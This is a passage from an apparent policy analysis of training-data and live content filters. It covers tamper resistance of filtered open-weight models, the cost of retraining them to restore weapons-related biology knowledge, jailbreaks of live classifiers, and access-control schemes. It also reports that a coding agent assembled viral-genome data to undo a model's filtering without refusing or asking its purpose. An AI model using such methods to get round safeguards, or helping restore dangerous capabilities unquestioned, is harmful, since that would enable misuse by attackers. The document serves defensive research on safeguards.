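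A developer filtering a fixed collection of ordinary web pages can check them more carefully, because nobody is trying to exploit the filter's threshold. By Deas and colleagues' counts, C4's word list removed about 30 million pages, of which about 166,000 were classed as African American English. Sending only those 166,000 to a slower, more accurate classifier would add little computation to the filtering.

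### Reweighting

Reweighting, as in DALL·E 2, can correct the proportions of the remaining data but can't restore what the filter removed. If a filter removed every photo of one breed of dog, counting photos of other breeds twice wouldn't teach the model what that breed looked like. Heavy weights may also make the model more likely to copy training images, since OpenAI found that internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced images that had many near-duplicates in the training data.

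The dialect text that remains after filtering may be a poor sample of the dialect. Doubling the weight of African American English in C4 would also double the weight of the song lyrics and corporate imitations included in it. A developer would do better to recover wrongly removed pages, or collect new text with the community's consent, before adjusting the weights.

A developer can also rebalance the classifier's own training data. Kim and colleagues retrained NSFW-T with equal numbers of examples from each variety of English, which removed the dialect penalty. They also kept an unbalanced dataset but drew equally from every group at each training step, which accounted for most of the benefit of a more elaborate method that focuses on whichever group has the highest error. With balanced training, the operator doesn't have to identify anyone's dialect in live use, but the developer needs labelled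 examples, which are scarce for many dialects.

### Rewriting text instead of deleting it

A developer can rewrite flagged text or add a warning instead of deleting it. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, propose this for historical books and newspapers in nine languages. This material is much scarcer than web text, and ordinary toxicity classifiers misjudge it. One classifier they tested was too sensitive to capital letters and to words such as "army". In one newspaper collection, a word on common lists of insults always referred to female dogs or other animals.

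Their own classifier scores text from 0 to 3 for violence and four kinds of prejudice. Mildly offensive passages stay in the collection with a warning, and a language model rewrites the worst ones. A warning preserves the original words, so a false positive does very little harm. Rewriting loses more, because a cleaned-up newspaper no longer shows how people wrote about minorities at the time. It may also erase a dialect, since a model asked to make a passage less offensive could easily turn it into standard English. A model trained on the rewritten passage would then still learn the facts in it but not how its author wrote.

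A live filter could translate each request into standard English, score the translation and let the model answer the original. Kim and colleagues translated their dialect requests back into standard English to check the meaning, and the translations' toxicity scores hardly differed from those of the original standard versions. That suggests the method could remove much of the bias, but a language model had produced those dialect requests from standard English, which probably made them easier to translate back. Real messages would be harder to translate, especially those with reclaimed slurs, and every request would need an extra step before the model could answer.

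## Undoing an error after release

An operator can correct a live filter while people are using it. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter by retraining the classifier, which is far less work than training a new language model. But the correction only helps with later exchanges. An attacker who has already copied dangerous instructions still has them, and a student who gave up on a blocked question gains nothing from the fix.

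Errors in filtering training data last longer than filter errors in live use, because their effects stay in the model's parameters until somebody trains the model further. If the filter removed something useful, the developer can teach it to the model later. If it missed something dangerous, methods for removing that knowledge from a finished model tend to hide it instead, so filtering the data again and training a new model is more dependable.

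### What an open release changes

A company that runs its model only on its own computers can make up for a curation error in other ways, such as setting the live filter to block a subject that the model should never have learned. An open-weight release takes that option away, because users can run the model without the filter. The company also can't recall an open model after its release, as the University of Oxford (2025) noted when it announced the study by O'Brien and colleagues.

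| Error | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The live filter blocks a harmless request | The company adjusts the filter | The user can switch the filter off |
| The live filter misses an attack | The company blocks the method in future | The attacker can switch the filter off anyway |
| The curation filter removed a harmless document | The company trains the model further or supplies the text | Anyone who has the text can do the same |
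| The curation filter missed a harmful document | The company relies on its live filter, suppresses the knowledge or trains a new model | The company can release a new version, but old copies keep the knowledge |

Further training works the same way whether the text the filter removed was harmless or harmful. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker who both wanted to restore a model's knowledge of virology would train it on virology papers, at about the same price. If false positives in an open-weight model are cheap to repair, an attacker can also cheaply restore the harmful knowledge that the filter correctly kept out.

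### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much training would restore the missing knowledge by training their models on 24,453 documents about biology related to weapons. Two passes through the documents came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates to each model's parameters. They compared their filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

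The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with post-training safeguards. Earlier safeguards of that kind had usually failed within several hundred steps. When the researchers instead trained the models on harmless text from Wikipedia, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions didn't change. Businesses often adapt open models to their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a safeguard like circuit breaking.

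Filtering gave much less protection when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They asked 1,000 questions, with and without the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, but models with circuit breaking did badly even with it, so the two methods complement each other. No model resisted further training combined with supplied text.

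O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool would add little in such cases, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a procedure spread across many papers, which a model could read much faster than a novice. Their test doesn't settle the matter, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. It shows only that a filtered model can find an answer in text it is given.

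### The price of a training run

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't very much. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, estimated the cost in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Maiwald and colleagues took this to cover all four runs, so one full run would need about 10 processor-hours and cost about $50. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost about $170, which is still very little.

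Maiwald and colleagues treat the 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to that amount. Even if full recovery took ten times as much training, it would cost only about $500.

Retraining a model from scratch to correct for a missed document would be much more expensive than putting removed knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as in the attack that restored the knowledge. At the same price per token, a new model would cost about $90,000, compared with $50 for the attack. Both models are small, and a company with a leading model would pay far more to retrain it.

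The $50 covers only computing. O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested that getting suitable text might be the real obstacle. The test questions and documents they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Text about real weapons might be even harder to assemble than the fairly harmless substitute they used. Maiwald and colleagues also note that a suitable dataset may not be available and that some attackers can't yet retrain a language model.

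How much these obstacles matter depends on the subject. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black tested them on Evo 2, an open model that predicts genetic sequences. Its developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to put some of this knowledge back. The agent assembled the data from public sources, and its responses included no refusals or questions about the purpose of the work. The project took one weekend and cost about $760.

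The repair was partial. On viruses in the new training data, the model's perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On other human viruses it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, a drop that could be due to chance. Lukosiute could also use published code, which an earlier expert team had lacked. Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model adds little risk because other public models do better on some of the tasks that matter for misuse. Still, the experiment suggests that neither data nor skill is much of an obstacle when the missing material is public and already in a standard format. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly found that further training could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases. It also found signs that the models had some of the worrying ability before any retraining.

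Instructions for making a weapon may be secret. They may also be incomplete or wrong, and an attacker may be unable to tell. But most of the text a curation filter removes came from the public web, and it is still there after the filter has run.

### Does filtering cause the resistance?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether O'Brien and colleagues' results come from filtering. A model's parameters can be written in many equivalent ways, just as 6 × 4 and 3 × 8 give the same product. Every version gives the same answers, but some may learn from new text faster than others.

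The researchers trained O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one for 293 steps each on weapons-related biology questions. They then repeated the training after rewriting each model's parameters in an equivalent form. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
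| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting removed the filtered model's apparent resistance on the training questions and more than half of it on new questions. It also made the unfiltered model look about as resistant as the filtered one, although nobody had removed any of its knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to make a model resist retraining.

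That goes further than the results on new questions, where the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind, although the runs varied by several points. The attack was also short and used test questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on scientific documents. Still, the experiment is a good reason to treat the 10,000-step figure as the result of a particular attack rather than a property of the filter. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that other attacks might work better.

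Rosati and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model can learn a subject quickly even if its parameters contain no information about the removed documents. They construct a simple model that meets this condition and learns the missing answers in a single step. Even a perfect filter therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn the subject. To guarantee that, a developer would also have to show something about how the model learns.

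### Viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment gives the most direct measurement of what a repair requires. They studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as ordinary language models learn from text. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. These models are usually open-weight, and someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus.

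The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made every model worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins but hardly affected predictions for other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size. On a test of mutations in viral proteins, scored as a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest, but the largest filtered model scored only 0.071 higher than the smallest. On other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models gained almost exactly the same amount from the increase in size.

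The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the damage to the largest model's predictions of missing parts. They were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made mutation predictions worse. Filtering made almost no difference to mutation predictions for influenza and related viruses, so a developer worried about influenza would have gained little from a filter that looked effective on average.

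The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, it cost about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model and about $1 for the 150-million-parameter one. All the models needed at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. These costs exclude the work of finding the proteins, but most of the relevant sequences are public.

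If the repair cost kept growing in proportion to model size, repairing a model 1,000 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost about $47,000 to $79,000. That would deter a lone amateur but not a well-funded group. The projection goes far beyond the data, which come from one type of model and a single training run for each version.

The low price also helps people whom the filter harms by mistake. The University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* describes how researchers used a model of the same type to find where mutations were likely to build up in the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. They needed only one sequence from the virus and one for comparison. A public health laboratory that received a filtered model could probably restore much of this ability for less than $80. Its model would become slightly worse at predicting other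 proteins, as the repaired models did. That loss was greater than any the filter had caused, but much smaller than the gain on viral proteins.

### Training against the removed text

Developers can try to make removed knowledge slower to recover. Rathi and Radford compared their medical filters with a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining, measuring how much retraining each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much retraining as the model with suppressed knowledge, while a model trained with individual medical words hidden needed 13 times as much. The more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering therefore doesn't hold in every setting.

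*DETER* instead suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining, taking one training step against some of the filtered-out documents after every 50 ordinary steps. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model then needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The third column is for a model pretrained on filtered data, with suppression applied afterward.

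| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then suppression | Token filtering | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

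In a model with 1 billion parameters, somebody could undo document filtering with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. With suppression during pretraining, it took about twenty times as many tokens. Suppression did little extra damage to ordinary abilities. The model with suppression did somewhat worse on biology questions than one with document filtering alone, but better than one with token filtering.

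The 2.09 million tokens required are only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and anyone can find that many tokens of medical papers. The number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as the models grew, whereas it rose with size for Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. A filter's effects are therefore not always harder to reverse in larger models.

The 0.10 million tokens in *DETER* and the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test measure different things. *DETER* tested how well models predict medical papers, which depends partly on style and vocabulary that a model can pick up quickly, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialised questions. Even after the two largest models with suppression in *DETER* had caught up at predicting papers and trained for longer, they still did worse on medical questions than the models with filtering alone.

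O'Brien and colleagues had tried another way to strengthen a filter, by adding false documents about biological threats to the final training phase. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions about real threats. *DETER* compared seven training goals and found that the simplest worked best. That goal lowers the probability of the real text without teaching the model what to predict instead.

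Suppression also depends on the classifier. If it misses a harmful document, the model learns from that document as it would from any other, and suppression counteracts this only if its effects spread beyond the documents it uses.

### Restoring knowledge for trusted users

A company that controls access to its model can use retrieval to repair false positives. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in a database that the model can search only when it is working for a trusted user. The company could add a wrongly removed paper to the database the same day and withdraw it just as easily, without changing the model. Retrieval suits questions that a paper answers directly, but for research that draws on a whole subject, the model may need to learn the subject in training.

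The company could instead train a second version of the model on the removed text and offer it only to approved users. This costs much less than training two models from scratch, but the company then has to run both versions, and more if virologists, security professionals and nuclear engineers each need a different one.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method that puts all the versions into one model. GRAM extends gradient routing, the training method described earlier, by reserving a separate group of parameters, or module, for each restricted subject. The company can switch each module on or off for each user. If the classifier wrongly flags a virology paper as harmful, what the model learns from it goes into the virology module, so approved virologists still benefit from it.

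The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using models with 800 million parameters. It performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the computing to train. In another test, they removed half of the labels identifying the documents' subjects. The filtered models then learned the restricted subjects about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for GRAM with its modules off. Roland and colleagues think that the modules absorbed much of the knowledge in the unlabelled documents, as gradient routing is meant to ensure. GRAM might therefore reduce the damage from both errors, though it has yet to be tried on a leading model or with post-training.

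Before an open release, the developer could delete the restricted modules. The remaining model resisted retraining about as well as a filtered one, but the researchers tested this with only about half a million tokens. Legitimate users of the open model would have to ask the developer for access to the full version or retrain their own copy.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the restricted abilities in the open model but locking them. Authorised users receive a secret key that rearranges about 5% of the parameters to unlock those abilities. In one test, the unlocked model could recite all 400 invented biographies, and the locked model could recite none. The researchers report that the lock withstood attempts to extract the hidden abilities by retraining, and that it can add as little as 5% to the cost of pretraining.

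The lock was tested only on harmless abilities, in models with up to 650 million parameters. Unlike knowledge that a filter kept out, the locked knowledge is present in every copy of the model, so the protection depends on keeping the key secret. If an authorised user leaked the key, the developer could use a new one for the next model but couldn't change the lock on copies people had already downloaded.

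## Choosing the two thresholds together

To get a harmful answer from a hosted model, an attacker needs a model that knows enough to give one and a live filter that misses the exchange. The curation threshold affects what the model knows, and the live threshold affects what gets through. If the two are independent, then

expected harmful answers = serious attempts × chance the model can answer × chance the live filter misses.

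Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts. A model trained on unfiltered data could answer 90% of them, and one trained on filtered data could answer 30%. A strict live filter misses 2% of attempts and a lenient one misses 10%. With open weights, attackers can run the model without a live filter. The table shows the expected number of harmful answers.

| Training data | Strict live filter | Lenient live filter | Open weights, no live filter |
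|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 18 | 90 | 900 |
| Filtered | 6 | 30 | 300 |

Filtering the training data always cuts the number of harmful answers by two-thirds, which is 12 fewer behind a strict live filter and 600 fewer with open weights. The training-data filter is therefore more useful when live protection is weaker.

A curation filter also changes the best live threshold, because a missed request does harm only if the model can answer it. Suppose one harmful answer is as bad as 10,000 blocked harmless exchanges. Missing a harmful request is then as bad, on average, as blocking 9,000 harmless exchanges with the unfiltered model and 3,000 with the filtered one. Under the cost-ratio rule, the unfiltered model's live filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being harmful, and the filtered model's should block any with more than about a 1 in 3,000 chance.

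A developer should therefore choose the curation threshold first, since it can't change after training, and then set the live threshold according to what the finished model can do.

### Adding the cost of false positives

Suppose the same service handles 10 million harmless exchanges while the 1,000 attempts take place. The lenient live filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, or 10,000, and the strict one blocks 1%, or 100,000. The curation filter makes the model worse at harmless subjects close to the target, and the developer considers this loss as bad as 30,000 blocked exchanges. If one harmful answer is as bad as H blocked exchanges, the total costs are:

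- lenient live filter only: 90H + 10,000
- strict live filter only: 18H + 100,000
- curation and a lenient live filter: 30H + 40,000
- curation and a strict live filter: 6H + 130,000

The first row of the next table shows the values of H for which each choice gives the smallest total loss. Each of the other rows changes one assumption. In the second row, blocked users get an answer from a weaker model, as with Fable 5, so each block does a fifth as much harm. In the third, the curation filter removes enough useful text to do as much harm as 600,000 blocked exchanges.

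| Assumption | Lenient live only | Curation and lenient live | Strict live only | Curation and strict live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | below 500 | 500 to 3,750 | never | above 3,750 |
| Weaker model answers | below 250 | never | 250 to 2,500 | above 2,500 |
| Curation loses much more | below 1,250 | never | 1,250 to 50,000 | above 50,000 |

With the original figures, a developer who sets H at 1,000 should filter the training data and use a lenient live filter. If a weaker model can answer blocked users, the same developer should leave the training data unfiltered and use a strict live filter. This may partly explain why Anthropic relied on broad live filters to release Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively to release the model safely and quickly.

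With open weights, the developer only has to compare 900 harmful answers with 300. Curation is then worthwhile if H exceeds 50 with the original figures, or 1,000 if curation loses much more useful text. For a hosted model with a strict live filter, H must exceed 2,500 or 50,000 respectively. If attackers made ten times as many attempts, all four cut-offs would be a tenth as high.

### Shared blind spots

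Multiplying the two chances assumes that the live filter is no more likely to miss a question the model can answer than one it can't. This may be too optimistic. If a curation filter misses documents about an obscure family of toxins, the model learns about them, and a live filter built from the same rules might miss questions about them too.

In the example, the filtered model can answer 300 of the 1,000 attempts, and the strict live filter misses 20. If the misses are independent of what the model knows, about 6 of them lead to harmful answers. If the live filter misses 5% of the questions the model can answer, there are 15 harmful answers. If all 20 misses are on questions the model can answer, there are 20 harmful answers, slightly more than the 18 expected without any curation, so the curation filter would have added nothing.

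Chen and colleagues built their curation filter with the same constitutional design that Anthropic uses for live filtering, so both filters could miss a subject that the written rules leave out. They didn't test whether the two filters miss the same things. The closest evidence comes from live classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers. They stopped more attacks by combining a probe with a separate classifier than by combining two separate classifiers, whose judgements were more alike.

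A curation filter and a live filter probably share fewer mistakes than two live filters do. Code words can get a conversation past a live filter without affecting the training data, and a dangerous paragraph in a long harmless document can get past only the curation filter. Developers can reduce the shared mistakes further by using a different kind of classifier for each filter and having different experts write the rules.

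A developer can also measure whether the two filters tend to miss the same subjects. With the live filter off, the developer asks the model trained on filtered data a set of harmful questions and keeps those it answers correctly. The developer then measures how often the live filter misses attempts to ask those questions. If this rate is well above the filter's overall miss rate, the developer should lower the live threshold for the subjects involved or retrain the live filter on them.

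Shared false positives have a milder effect. If the curation filter has already made the model bad at a harmless subject, users lose little more when the live filter blocks questions about it. But both mistakes then affect the same people.

### Which numbers can be compared

Raw thresholds from different classifiers aren't comparable, so researchers compare what the classifiers do to the same text. To compare curation filters, Rathi and Radford set each one to remove 20% of the training tokens and measured what the models had learned. Cunningham and colleagues set each live filter to refuse 0.1% of the chats in the same public collection and counted successful attacks.

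Even these percentages depend on what is counted. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's live filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Anthropic's earlier weapons filter flagged 0.05% of traffic. These two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's filters cover many more subjects. If each session had 20 exchanges and the flags fell at random, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of exchanges.

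Comparing a curation filter with a live filter requires a common measure, such as the harm to legitimate users for each harmful answer prevented. In the original example, which starts with only a lenient live filter, adding curation prevents 60 harmful answers but leads to 30,000 more blocked exchanges, or 500 for each answer prevented. Making the live filter strict instead prevents 72 but blocks 90,000 more exchanges, or 1,250 for each. Once curation is in place, a strict live filter prevents only 24 more harmful answers, with 3,750 exchanges blocked for each. A developer can keep making whichever change does the least harm to legitimate users per harmful answer prevented, and stop when the next change would do more harm than preventing a harmful answer justifies.

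### The case for strict curation

People are more likely to get past a live filter that misses attacks at random if they keep trying. Suppose 100 people each ask a different harmful question ten times. A strict filter that misses 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of letting each person through at least once. About 16 of the 100 people get an answer from a model trained on unfiltered data, and about 5 from a model trained on filtered data. After 100 tries each, the numbers are about 78 and 26. The company may ban some of these people first. Repeated attempts can't get an answer from a model that never learned it, unless the attacker supplies the missing information.

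Curating the training data also helps when the live filter isn't running, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms. If 10 of the 1,000 attempts bypass the filter, they produce 9 harmful answers from a model trained on unfiltered data and 3 from one trained on filtered data. This increases the totals expected with a strict live filter, 18 and 6, by about half.

O'Brien and colleagues also argue that if a model withstands many kinds of tampering, this is strong evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability altogether. This argument applies even to hosted models. A company could use such evidence to argue that its model is safe to release. The finding that rewriting a model's parameters can remove much of its apparent resistance weakens this evidence, but the company would at least be relying on more than its live filter.

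### The case for keeping the data

The main argument for relying on live filters is that a company can change them as it learns more. Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 after US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new cybersecurity classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. About five weeks later, the company narrowed its biology filter. It had made one live filter stricter and another more lenient without retraining the model.

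The evidence for live filters is also more relevant to current models. Companies have tested these filters on leading models, with real traffic and paid attackers. The main experiments on filtering language models' training data used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and a much larger model might learn more from the documents a filter misses. Users can also put the missing information in a prompt, which defeats even a perfect training-data filter.

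For a hosted model, the choice depends mostly on how much useful knowledge is closely related to the harmful knowledge being filtered. Removing a few thousand documents about making nerve agents is worthwhile in case the live filter fails, because the model loses little else. But if the live filter works well, removing most of virology would sacrifice a lot of useful knowledge to prevent a few more harmful answers.

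### Dangerous facts in a hosted model

The developer should set a low live threshold for precise knowledge, such as the steps for making a nerve agent. Cunningham and colleagues' production filter held up well in testing while flagging very little ordinary traffic, so strict protection no longer requires blocking many ordinary users. Good evidence supports a low threshold, but less supports any exact setting, because outside experts found universal jailbreaks for a similar filter.

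The curation threshold should also be fairly low, but the developer should stop lowering it when the model starts to get worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues' results are moderately strong evidence for moderate filtering. The case for filtering more is weak, because a good live filter leaves less harm for curation to prevent.

### Dangerous facts in an open-weight model

With open weights, the curation threshold should be much lower, even if the model becomes noticeably worse at neighbouring subjects. Legitimate users can train some of that knowledge back in. The developer can recommend a live filter to businesses that build on the model, and those businesses should set its threshold for their own users. This won't stop an attacker who runs the model without the filter.

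Following this advice is fairly certain to help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. If half the attackers first retrained the filtered model until it could answer 90% of their questions, the expected number of harmful answers would rise from 300 to 600. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted much more retraining than models with other safeguards, but later work suggests that restoring missing knowledge can take little retraining.

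Filtering has to begin early. Rathi and Radford found that waiting until 40% of the way through training made their filter about ten times less effective. A developer can also add circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues found that it made a filtered model better at resisting prompts that contained example questions and answers.

Some abilities are hard to filter out, as Moonshot found with hacking. If the ability that remains after filtering would be too dangerous for the public to have, the developer should keep the weights private.

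### Toxicity and compliance

To make a model less likely to insult people or comply with harmful requests, a developer should usually set a higher curation threshold than it would for weapons information, so that the filter removes only the worst text. Very strict filters made Longpre and colleagues' model worse at detecting toxicity, and made Maini and colleagues' model more likely to stop refusing harmful requests after further training.

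This is moderately good evidence against very strict filtering, although the strict filters also removed harmless text. Li and colleagues' case for adding toxic posts is more tentative because it is based on small models. Keeping toxic passages and labelling them as unsafe seems better than removing them all or adding more.

The live threshold for insults can be higher than for weapons, because a missed insult does much less damage. It should depend on the audience, and a service for children might justify a low one. To catch harmful compliance, the live filter should look for the dangerous content itself. It should apply the strict weapons threshold to a compliant answer about nerve agents, whatever tendency led the model to give it.

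The advice on curation is much the same for open-weight models, because filtering doesn't make toxic behaviour hard to restore. A developer releasing a model without post-training has more reason to filter, since nothing else will reduce its toxic output.

### Dual-use knowledge that professionals need

Some dangerous knowledge is part of ordinary medical research. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A curation filter that removed papers on such work would make the model less useful to every researcher.

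For a hosted model, the curation threshold for such material should therefore be high, so that most of it stays in the training data. The live threshold should be low for the public and higher for professionals the company has vetted. Anthropic takes this approach to live filtering, and its public biology filter blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless.

Rathi and Radford agree that dual-use information is hard to filter well but consider filtering the safer option because attackers can bypass other safeguards. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters suggest that live protection may have improved. Anthropic reports that participants in a public reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

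Keeping the data is therefore reasonable for a hosted model with strong live filters, but confidence in this conclusion is only moderate because it depends on those filters and on good vetting. With open weights, no single threshold serves both professionals and the public. A developer could filter the open model's training data strictly and host a fuller version for professionals.

### One version for the public and another for vetted users

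Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer could make the fully capable version by training a copy of the filtered one on the removed material.

Anthropic already offers two versions of the same model, Fable and Mythos, with different live filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams can also apply for advanced cyber abilities on some of the company's other models. Using different live filters on one model is cheaper than maintaining two sets of parameters, but a jailbreak of Fable's filters could expose abilities that a model trained on filtered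 data would never have learned.

Access can depend on the subject as well as the user. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more detailed system that refuses borderline requests by default and lets users unlock categories of knowledge. Its examples in biology range from basic knowledge to viral surface proteins, and the checks include proof of identity and a biosafety certificate. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends a similar approach to hacking, in which approved security researchers can ask for working demonstrations of software flaws. It warns that companies may hesitate to grant such access widely without policymakers' approval, because they fear liability.

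How well two versions work depends heavily on the vetting. In the original example, a filtered model with a strict live filter gives 6 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts. Suppose the company also offers vetted users an unfiltered model with no live filter, and 10 of the 1,000 attempts come from attackers who have passed the vetting. Those 10 attempts produce 9 harmful answers, more than the other 990 combined. If more than 13 of the attempts came through the vetted version, the two versions together would give more harmful answers than an unfiltered model behind a strict live filter for everyone.

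A lenient live filter on the vetted version would help a lot. If it missed 10% of harmful requests, the arrangement would remain better as long as fewer than about 143 of the 1,000 attempts came from vetted users. The filter would wrongly block few requests from professionals, and the company would keep a record of suspicious requests.

Outsiders can judge only part of such an arrangement. Companies describe their live filters and access schemes in some detail, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering harmful training data did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had tested the result. OpenAI's more recent summary for GPT-6 Astra lists the kinds of filter the company may use. To show how its two thresholds work together, a company would also have to publish what the model can do with the live filter off and how often the filter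 misses questions the model can answer.
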